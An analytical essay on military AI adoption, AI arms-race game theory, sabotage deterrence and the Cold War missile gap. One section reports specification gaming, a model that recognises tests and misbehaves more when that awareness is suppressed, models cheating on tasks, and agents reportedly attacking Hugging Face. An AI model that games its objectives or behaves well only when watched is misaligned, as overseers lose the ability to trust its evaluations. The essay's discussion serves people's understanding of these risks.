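Officers may judge AI advice better than civilians do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for skill at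 the task, trust in AI and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians treated the two almost alike.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but nobody assigned it at random. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. The experiment also didn't test whether participants would notice a danger when the AI gave no warning. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

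Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure, which would make distrust the larger problem, is doubtful because it implies that participants rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of trials matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in only about half of those. The count probably includes many people who kept their answer because it was already right.

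Language models, like people, may trust automated systems too much. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports automation bias in both people and language models during a simulated nuclear warning. A student project is limited evidence, but a ministry that wants one model to check another should test for this bias.

### Failures and allegations

The clearest confirmed failures are decades old. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) recalls that in 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame those deaths partly on a mistake by an automated aid and partly on an established habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Engineers had written the Patriot's rules by hand, so the cases are weak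 evidence of how often modern AI models fail. But they show that trained crews can trust a machine too much without any forecast of superintelligence encouraging them.

Crews can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgement instead.

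Evidence about newer systems mostly concerns speed. With the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help find targets, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did work that had taken over two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly relied on Maven to strike thousands of targets. Kahn and colleagues do not give an error rate for either use. Refusing to use Maven would have wasted many people's time if it is accurate. But if it is less accurate than commanders think, twenty people will struggle to notice, and a force that has reassigned the other two thousand can't easily go back to the old method.

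The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and cite later reporting that commanders had set the level of confidence they required in a target. If so, the commanders accepted a known risk of error, which is a different failing from overestimating the software. It would be no less serious for the people targeted, but better test scores would not correct it.

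The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has found a weakness in the Pentagon testing that should catch such problems, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. After staff cuts at the Pentagon's weapons test office, the remaining officers told GAO that they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their field, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap matters for drones, which an enemy will try to jam. GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify one that had.

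Field trials can reveal early that a system isn't ready. Between 2021 and 2023 the Pentagon field-tested 23 experimental projects that it considered especially promising. Only nine, fewer than half, proved mature enough to hand over for further development and production, though not all of the 23 projects involved AI.

### The Replicator drones

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years. The systems were meant to be cheap enough that commanders could risk losing them, and the first round would cost about $1 billion. The Pentagon probably did not field that many by the deadline.

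The usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first round of the Replicator programme, said at a public event that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" by the time he left, with "thousands more on contract" (DefenseScoop, 2025). He had left in June, two months before the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) says that only hundreds had arrived by summer 2025, citing one former official. Responsible Statecraft then gave "hundreds" as the total at the August deadline. The actual total is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

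Senior officials sounded more confident. Hicks said in January 2025 that the programme was on track. In June, the month Allen left, Defense Secretary Hegseth testified that it had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal later reported delays, rising costs and software trouble. These are press claims, but the Pentagon did move the programme to a new unit under Special Operations Command.

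In *Move Fast and Scale*, their own history of the programme, Hicks and her former speechwriter (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough in time. They say a small team set the target in summer 2023. The team checked whether the armed forces' current and proposed budgets already included suitable systems, or early versions of them, and judged that these could mature within two years. The plan also assumed that Congress would pass budgets more or less normally. The 2024 budget came six months late, and Congress passed no regular defence budget for 2025.

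A late budget was a foreseeable risk, since the department had spent nearly five of the previous twelve or so years under stopgap funding. The military analyst Bill Greenwalt also warned a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances. Hicks and Sherman have reputations to defend, but their account suggests the planners misjudged their own institutions at least as much as the technology.

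Pentagon schedules are often too hopeful, whether or not AI is involved. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined 104 of the most expensive weapons programmes and found "overly optimistic time frames" and an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability, according to Air Force Times. Delivering hundreds of drones in under two years is quick by that standard, although a small drone is much easier to build than a submarine.

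Deliveries also don't show whether the drones would work in a war over Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service asks whether they can fly far enough for the Pacific and operate in its weather. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into such questions in July 2024, and it was still open in January 2026.

The target was ambitious mainly because of China's progress. Hicks wanted large numbers of cheap drones to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. She announced the programme nine months before *Situational Awareness* appeared, so neither that essay nor *AI 2027* can have influenced it. Vendors may have encouraged the optimism, but according to Hicks and Sherman, officials set the target.

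### Systems that pass their tests

More testing would catch a drone that can't fly in heavy rain, but it might not catch an AI model that behaves well only during tests. CNAS argues in *Off Target* that armed forces have so far limited their use of AI mainly because it wasn't capable enough, and that a lack of trust will increasingly limit it instead.

The argument depends on the difference between an unreliable system and a misaligned one, which pursues a goal its makers did not intend. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. In another, an AI learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right end of an obstacle course. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ran past it to the right end.

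Both systems looked successful in training. A more capable version of either could be worse, because it would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. CNAS gives the military example of a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things and gets better at finding them.

Language models may also recognise when they are being tested, as Kokotajlo warned the Senate. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, up from less than 10 per cent for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. A ministry that saw only the ordinary test results would have thought the model safer than it was.

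CNAS expects the problem to be worse in military use. War produces situations that training didn't cover, and an enemy will deliberately create more of them. Developers also train their models to be honest and harmless, but a military model may have to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help kill people, and do so only when authorised.

Some evidence points the other way, including some in CNAS's own paper. Critics have called many of the laboratory scenarios contrived. Two models from OpenAI and Anthropic often cheated on their tasks, but their more capable successors misbehaved less, so misalignment does not always grow with capability. There has been little research on whether a military setting makes models behave worse. CNAS wrote in March 2026 that misbehaviour had been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems. Four months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which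 makes laboratory results harder to dismiss as artificial.

CNAS calls the urgency of the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy appropriate, citing measured progress in AI and China's military ambitions rather than a scenario. It wants agencies to buy from at least two independent developers so that they can use one company's model to check another's. It also recommends exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, with the same access to email and code that the real model would have. These exercises test the safeguards without relying on the model to reveal its intentions.

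#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

CNAS attributes a confrontation between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 partly to disagreement over how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in military work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement about the talks on 26 February. CNAS also cites a CNBC headline from two weeks later, in which the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that Anthropic's Claude would "pollute" the defence supply chain.

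CNAS does not say which tasks were in dispute or how often either side expected the models to fail. The two sides could test the model together on the military task to settle a disagreement about the failure rate, but not one about how many failures are acceptable. In either case, a buyer should take a developer's doubts about its own product seriously because they may lose the developer sales, although a company may also exaggerate a danger to protect its reputation.

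### The cost of waiting

Many people in defence believe that armed forces more often make the opposite mistake of leaving working technology unused. Pentagon leaders told Congress's auditors that the department was not adopting commercial technology at the speed and scale it needed, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). GAO also found that new robotic systems in the US Navy must compete for money with established weapons that already have priority, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*.

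Hicks and Sherman blame the military services' culture for much of this. When Robert Gates was defense secretary, he struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that drones belonged in their future, even while troops in Iraq and Afghanistan needed the surveillance. The Navy spent years developing a drone to scout and strike from aircraft carriers, then turned it into a tanker that refuels other planes. Hicks and Sherman concede that the change may have been the wisest choice.

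Their best example of the harm delay can do is the mine-resistant truck, which has no AI in it. Gates pushed through the purchase of thousands of these trucks, and American troops in them suffered about 75 per cent fewer casualties than those in Humvees. If a unit was losing 40 people a month, killed or wounded, in Humvees, three more months of testing would have led to about 90 casualties that the new trucks would have prevented.

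An AI tool could have a similar effect, for example by warning of incoming drones. But the calculation works only if the equipment does what its buyers expect, and the trucks' buyers had good reason to expect that it would. GAO attributed the programme's success partly to its use of proven technologies and products already on sale. Much of the testing was therefore already done, and the Pentagon could produce the trucks while it finished the rest.

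An armed force can follow that example with AI by starting with tasks in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, such as sorting maintenance reports. For targeting, it could run the new tool beside the old method for a few months and compare the results, as long as it keeps the analysts who know the old method. The force would have to pay for both at once. Even a commander who can't wait for the comparison would need those analysts to catch the tool's mistakes.

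## The risk of overestimating a rival

An armed force can test its own AI and find out that it is weaker than expected, but officials have to judge a rival's AI from published models, pictures of data centres and whatever spies report. A mistake can last for years, as the American belief in a Soviet "missile gap" did.

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how such mistakes lead to conflict. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he described leaders who are too pessimistic about a rival's reasons for arming. They know their own weapons are for defence and assume the rival knows it too, so they take the rival's weapons as proof of hostility. In a 1978 article, he analysed the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and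 when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

AI fits the second condition well. A model that finds flaws in a ministry's own network can also find them in an enemy's, and a data centre looks much the same from above whatever kind of model is being trained there. A government may therefore think its rival is close to building decisive AI, meaning AI that would give its owner lasting military superiority, when the rival is years away or isn't trying.

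### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. For each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

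Their surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% chance of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In these examples, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's gain too little from cutting corners to bother, but a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut them. The second row is an exception. Its two teams are less hostile, and they are safer when they know both capabilities than when each knows only its own. Halving the enmity lets a leader who can see its lead take twice the precautions, but it makes less difference to a team that has to guess whether it is ahead.

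Armstrong and colleagues did not model false beliefs, but these are easy to add. At an enmity of 1, a leader who knows both capabilities should choose a safety level equal to its lead, because that is the highest level at which it can still beat a rival who takes no precautions. The next table shows what happens if the leader misjudges its lead.

| True lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Winner | Chance of disaster |
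|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Rival | About 50% |

A leader who overestimates the rival raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 70 per cent and gains nothing, since it would have won anyway. A leader who underestimates the rival loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls because the rival can win while still taking some precautions. A government that cares only about winning would fear underestimating more, while one that cares mainly about avoiding a disaster would fear overestimating more.

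In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. In their formula, a state whose score is half a point higher wins 73 per cent of the time if the race is not very decisive, and 99 per cent of the time if it is five times as decisive. They found that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, the safety gained when states discover they are far apart and relax outweighs the safety lost when they discover they are close and panic. The race in *AI 2027* is highly decisive, because a lead of a few months may settle it.

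Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in speed and too little in safety. They cite Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants' choices depended on their position in the race, and their general appetite for risk explained little, though they chose unsafe development less often when the risk to themselves was high. A laboratory game doesn't reproduce how governments make decisions, so the result is only suggestive about them. But it implies that cautious officials might take risks if they wrongly believed they were behind.

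When a state really is behind, its behavior may depend on how hostile the two sides are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of risky technology races, a moderately hostile state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile and capable one may take the risk anyway.

### RAND's race to AGI

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries would choose to race. In their model, each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster one that neglects safety. One country gets there first and receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer damage *c*. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one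 half.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The table gives the expected payoffs for two levels of damage.

| Choice | Damage of 10 | Damage of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 56 for that country, 24 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 40 each |

If the damage is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the damage is 20, a country does best by copying the other, so restraint by both is stable, but so is a race. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is:

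(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating when its rival doesn't. In the example, it is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

Beliefs about the rival matter most in the second case. With damage of 20, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other is accelerating is below 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent, either choice has an expected payoff of 52.8. Two governments that both prefer restraint could end up racing if each saw a 30 per cent chance that the other had already started.

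Expecting AGI soon can encourage either racing or restraint, depending on how much damage a government thinks AGI would do. In another version of the game, countries choose a pace and receive smaller benefits each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the chance of its arriving in any round rises from 10 to 40 per cent. If the damage is 10, restraint holds only if careful development brings in at least 4 more per round than accelerating, up from 0.7. If the damage is 20, restraint becomes easier to sustain, because the damage is closer and exceeds the gain from racing.

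*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues on similar grounds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so its conclusion depends on governments believing the risk is roughly that high.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries in their model share the same information and view of the risks, which real countries may not. They also assume that AGI will certainly arrive and that the two countries would value it equally. The last assumption is especially doubtful for the United States and China.

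### What China's leaders want

Abraham and colleagues say there is evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models, while China may concentrate on spreading them through its economy. They cite a 2025 *Financial Times* article by the China historian Julian Gewirtz and the views of the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. The expert who called the focus on AGI American in *The New York Times* took a similar position. So far, events fit this view better than *AI 2027*, since the nationalisation it predicted had not appeared by August 2026. Chinese companies also let anyone download models that are only months behind the best American ones. A government that thought such models would soon decide wars would have good reason to stop the companies from releasing them.

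Chinese leaders may still be interested in AGI despite this evidence. A company can release its models to win customers while still trying to build AGI, and a government can run a secret programme while publicly promoting AI in factories. China's models are close enough to the best that its leaders could change course quickly. If nobody in Beijing is discussing the risks, as Thomas Mahnken suspected at the House hearing, China's leaders would be unlikely to slow down for fear of losing control of AI once they decided to race.

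The evidence therefore suggests that China is putting widespread use of AI first, but its actions so far may not predict what it would do if the United States began a crash programme.

The RAND game shows why that difference matters. Suppose the damage is 20 and coming second is worth 70 to China, because it cares most about using AGI widely, but only 20 to the United States. If the United States holds back, China gets 85 by holding back too and 71 by accelerating, so it holds back. If the United States accelerates because it wrongly believes China is racing, China gets 59 by holding back and 65 by accelerating, so it starts to race. To American officials, this looks like proof that they were right.

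### Threatening to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter each other from such a race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Since every state expects this, none should try. The paper argues that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be dangerous, partly because it would invite Chinese countermeasures.

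AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects mainly that the proposal depends on governments being able to judge each other's progress. A nuclear missile leaves no doubt about who launched it, but an advance in AI may consist of a better algorithm that a few people know about. A state could miss a rival's advance and act too late, or imagine one and attack an ordinary data centre. If China's leaders do not expect superintelligence soon, they would probably see such an attack as unprovoked aggression.

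In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford traces the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to the claim that whoever gets superintelligence first could gain a decisive advantage even over states with nuclear weapons. This claim makes the threat of sabotage credible, but it also gives a leading state a strong reason to hide its project or protect it underground. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM makes miscalculation more likely and never settles into a stable balance, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour. A nuclear first strike brings devastating retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state might reasonably hope to sabotage its rival and suffer only limited damage in return.

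In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think states would be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a doctrine, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. They may be right about the temptation, but it arises only in governments that believe a decisive breakthrough is near. The more officials accept this claim from the scenarios, the more dangerous it is for them to misjudge a rival's progress.

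A more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), modelled the United States and China and found that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that each side would choose sabotage. Repeated play made the outcome worse, as did adding "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues found that repeated play could support restraint if the benefits of careful development were large enough. The results differ because the two models give the players different choices and rewards, which officials should check before relying on either. In both, a shared fear of catastrophe could make cooperation possible.

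### When a forecast reverses a decision

A simple calculation shows how much depends on a government's estimate of a rival. Suppose a crash programme costs $60 billion and prevents a loss of $200 billion if the rival is near a breakthrough, but achieves nothing otherwise. The programme is worth the money if the probability that the rival is near a breakthrough, multiplied by the avoided loss, exceeds the cost. In this case, that probability must be above 30 per cent.

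If the government puts the probability at 10 per cent, the expected benefit is $20 billion and it should refuse, but at 40 per cent the expected benefit is $80 billion and it should go ahead. A persuasive scenario could raise an adviser's estimate from 10 to 40 per cent without providing any new information about the rival.

The programme may also provoke the rival. Suppose that, if no breakthrough was near, the programme has a one in four chance of frightening the rival into its own crash programme, which later does $200 billion of damage.

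| Believed probability that a breakthrough is near | Expected benefit | Cost of the programme | Expected cost of provoking the rival | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | $60 billion | $45 billion | −$85 billion |
| 40% | $80 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion | −$10 billion |
| 60% | $120 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion | +$40 billion |

The government should now refuse at 40 per cent as well, because the break-even point rises from 30 to 44 per cent. At 40 per cent, the decision depends on whether the chance of provoking the rival is above or below about 17 per cent, so the minister needs an estimate of that chance as well as a date for the breakthrough. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that governments have historically made little use of forecasts, partly because a probability alone does not show how a decision would change it. They want forecasters to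 estimate what would happen under different policies.

Officials also have a personal reason to prefer the crash programme. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from preparing too late is vivid and easy to trace to whoever failed to act. The harm from preparing too early is spread over many people and years. An official who ignores a real breakthrough will face an inquiry, but one who spends $60 billion responding to an imaginary one can say that the danger was real at the time, or that the programme deterred the rival. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to overestimate the rival, even if both mistakes would harm the country equally.

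### Forecasts that help themselves come true

If a crash programme does provoke the rival, the forecast that led to it will seem to have been correct. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The semiconductor industry adopted it as a baseline for its technology plans, and companies expected to lose business if they fell behind it.

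Sarma and colleagues consider this partly good, since a shared date can help people coordinate safety research as well as chip production. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, so they may make and reinforce the same mistakes. Pessimistic forecasts can also come true, by discouraging investment.

The comparison is limited because chip makers were following a published curve that they could check against each year's products. Rival governments have no agreed curve for AGI, and each can only guess what the other has concluded from the same forecast. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If *AI 2027* persuades enough officials to slow AI development, as its authors would like, its dates will look too early.

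It is hard to show that a scenario sped up the AI race, because the race was already under way. Aschenbrenner based his forecast on computing power that was already growing about threefold a year. If that rate stays the same after his essay, the essay has had no visible effect on it. A faster rate would suggest an effect but not prove one, because DeepSeek's model alarmed Washington in the same few months that *AI 2027* appeared.

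Researchers could look for stronger evidence by comparing agencies whose staff were briefed on a scenario with similar agencies briefed a year later, to see whether the first group asked for money sooner. The best evidence would be a record showing that a decision-maker opposed a programme, read the scenario and then approved it, but such records usually stay secret for decades.

To show that a scenario had started a race between governments, researchers would also need evidence from China, such as a planning document that gave an American AGI programme as the reason for a Chinese one. As of mid-2026, the American government had no AGI project for China to respond to, although a commission had recommended one. The scenarios might still have sped up the race between companies.

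### When underestimating is worse

Jervis also recognised the danger of underestimating a rival. Concessions may calm a frightened rival but encourage an aggressive one, as Britain and France found with Hitler in the 1930s. A government that dismisses signs of a real breakthrough could lose its chance to respond.

The best argument for fearing underestimation more than overestimation is the size of the possible loss. If a rival's decisive AI would cost the country $1 trillion instead of $200 billion, the crash programme in the example is worth its cost at any probability above about 10 per cent, even with the same risk of provoking the rival. An official who refused the programme because they thought the chance was 5 per cent, when it was really 30, would be making a serious mistake.

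But a large potential loss does not justify the programme by itself. If the programme has only a one in four chance of preventing the loss, the break-even probability rises from 10 to about 37 per cent. If the programme is sure to work but could provoke a race that also costs $1 trillion, the break-even probability is about 25 per cent. People who argue from the size of the catastrophe often leave out the risk of provoking a race, although an unnecessary race to superintelligence could do as much damage as losing a real one.

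The decision also depends on how much time the government has. If the rival's breakthrough is at least three years away and the programme needs only one, the government can spend a year improving its intelligence before it decides. If both would take three years, waiting could let the rival get there first. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers compiled by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself. A government has more reason to improve its intelligence if it fears the uncertain period most, and more reason to avoid alarming its rival if it fears the race.

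Underestimating a rival is clearly a worse mistake than overestimating it when the remedy is cheap and threatens nobody, as with better protection against theft at AI companies. If that protection costs little compared with the damage a stolen model could do, it is worth buying even when the rival is probably not close enough to use one. It also gives the rival little reason for alarm, so a government that overestimated the danger loses at most the price of the protection.

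## Earlier cases in which governments acted on alarming forecasts

Governments misjudged their rivals' weapons and computers long before *AI 2027* appeared. Many of the records are now open, so historians can compare the forecasts with what the rivals had. In some cases they can also tell who believed a forecast and how those people acted on it.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They called this the missile gap. The United States still relied mainly on bombers, and planners feared that a surprise attack with a few hundred missiles could destroy most of them on the ground. Soviet leaders could then attack or blackmail the country without fearing much retaliation.

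In July 1955 American military attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers at an air show in Moscow. Air Force intelligence guessed that about twice as many existed, worked out how many more a factory of that size could build, and assumed that a second factory would follow. In 1956 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 such bombers within four or five years. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA, the journalist Fred Kaplan points out that 500 was also roughly the number the Soviet Union would need to hit its targets, according to American studies. Analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to do this, and gave more weight to evidence that fitted this assumption.

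CIA economists found the mistake by checking the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was therefore building bombers in batches of five, not the ten that the estimate had assumed. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that the Soviet air force had also flown the same planes past the attachés several times, although Kaplan's chapter calls this theory unconfirmed.

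The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had given up bombers in favour of missiles, and predicted that it would have 500 ICBMs, the same number they had earlier predicted for bombers. Kaplan writes that they expected this force by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviet Union rushed. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which contains a review written in 1968, gives an earlier range, mid-1960 to mid-1961.

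They later lowered the forecast, but it was still far too high. The table compares their February 1960 estimate with the launcher count that analysts eventually established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The lowest figure in the main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times the actual figure. The forecast's range covered only the possibilities that most of the agencies took seriously, though a reader might have taken its width as a sign of caution.

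#### Who believed it

Some of the people who believed in a missile gap stood to gain from it. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which meant money for the Air Force. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests, worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile. Symington hoped to run for president, and he and other Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the supposed gap to attack President Eisenhower.

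The CIA's analysts also predicted far too many Soviet missiles, even though they had no financial interest in a high estimate. They shared the assumption that Soviet leaders were preparing to strike first. A dozen missiles would have been too few for that, so the analysts were slow to consider that the Soviet force might be so small.

Army and Navy intelligence made more accurate estimates, but both services competed with the Air Force for money and so had their own reasons to prefer low numbers. The head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, which gave other agencies some reason to ignore him.

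The closest parallel to *Situational Awareness* in this case is "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article by Albert Wohlstetter of RAND published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He argued that American bombers were so vulnerable that the United States might be unable to retaliate against a Soviet attack. The article caused a sensation among foreign-policy specialists and gave Eisenhower's critics a more respectable argument than a count of missiles. Wohlstetter considered the count irrelevant, but his conclusion still depended on high estimates of the Soviet force.

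He and his colleagues at RAND had tested their conclusions on attacks with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought this more than cautious. But from 1959 they received estimates only from the Air Force, and did not know that other agencies expected as few as 50 missiles. An official who checks a policy against several AI scenarios could make the same mistake if all the scenarios come from people who expect rapid progress.

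Eisenhower resisted. He had asked an aide to find out what had become of the missing bombers, and he knew about the U-2, a secret spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. He could not tell his critics about the plane, so they thought he was complacent.

#### The evidence that was missing

By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs, and Lanphier's company thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. The low count could have meant that the forecast was wrong, but Lanphier concluded that the CIA had miscounted. Nobody had found a missile base outside the test range either, but according to the CIA review, analysts decided that a lack of firm evidence did not show there were no bases.

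That argument was reasonable while American planes had not photographed most of the places where the missiles might be, but it weakens as a search covers more ground. Suppose analysts put the chance of a large missile force at 60 per cent, and photographs of half the likely areas show nothing. If the whole force would fit on one site, the chance falls only to 43 per cent. If it would need ten sites scattered at random, a search of half the areas would miss all ten about once in a thousand times, so the chance falls to well below 1 per cent.

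The search widened in August 1960, when the first successful flight of the CORONA spy satellites brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Premier Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were a bluff. By 21 September the agencies had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. That day's estimate, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), lowered the figure for the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still thought there were about 50.

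Better evidence also improved the forecasts. The September estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, about as many as analysts had thought. Most of these were within range of Europe, so America's allies faced a real missile threat throughout the false alarm.

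#### What the alarm changed

Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to begin or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. After taking office, Kennedy ordered the "entire missile program" to go faster and brought forward Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, by nine to ten months, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *First Hundred Days New Frontier* (1961). He did not have conclusive evidence at the time. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that it was late 1961 before satellites settled whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

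The correction slowed the build-up without reversing it. That autumn, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended buying 100 Minuteman missiles for protected silos in the next budget, while the Air Force wanted 600. The memorandum's plan for missiles and bombers would still cost $31.3 billion over five years. The United States would have built ICBMs without the false forecast of a missile gap, so the forecast can explain only part of the programme's speed and size. Some of the money also went on missiles hidden in submarines, which were useful however many missiles the Soviet Union had, because a surprise attack could not easily destroy them.

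Soviet records opened since then suggest that the Americans had misjudged Soviet aims as well as Soviet strength. Naftali says that Soviet leaders feared an American attack, and that in late 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumer goods. Khrushchev bluffed to hide Soviet military weakness. According to the historian John Prados, he also had a spy in Washington with access to the American estimates, so he could have learned that the bluff was working.

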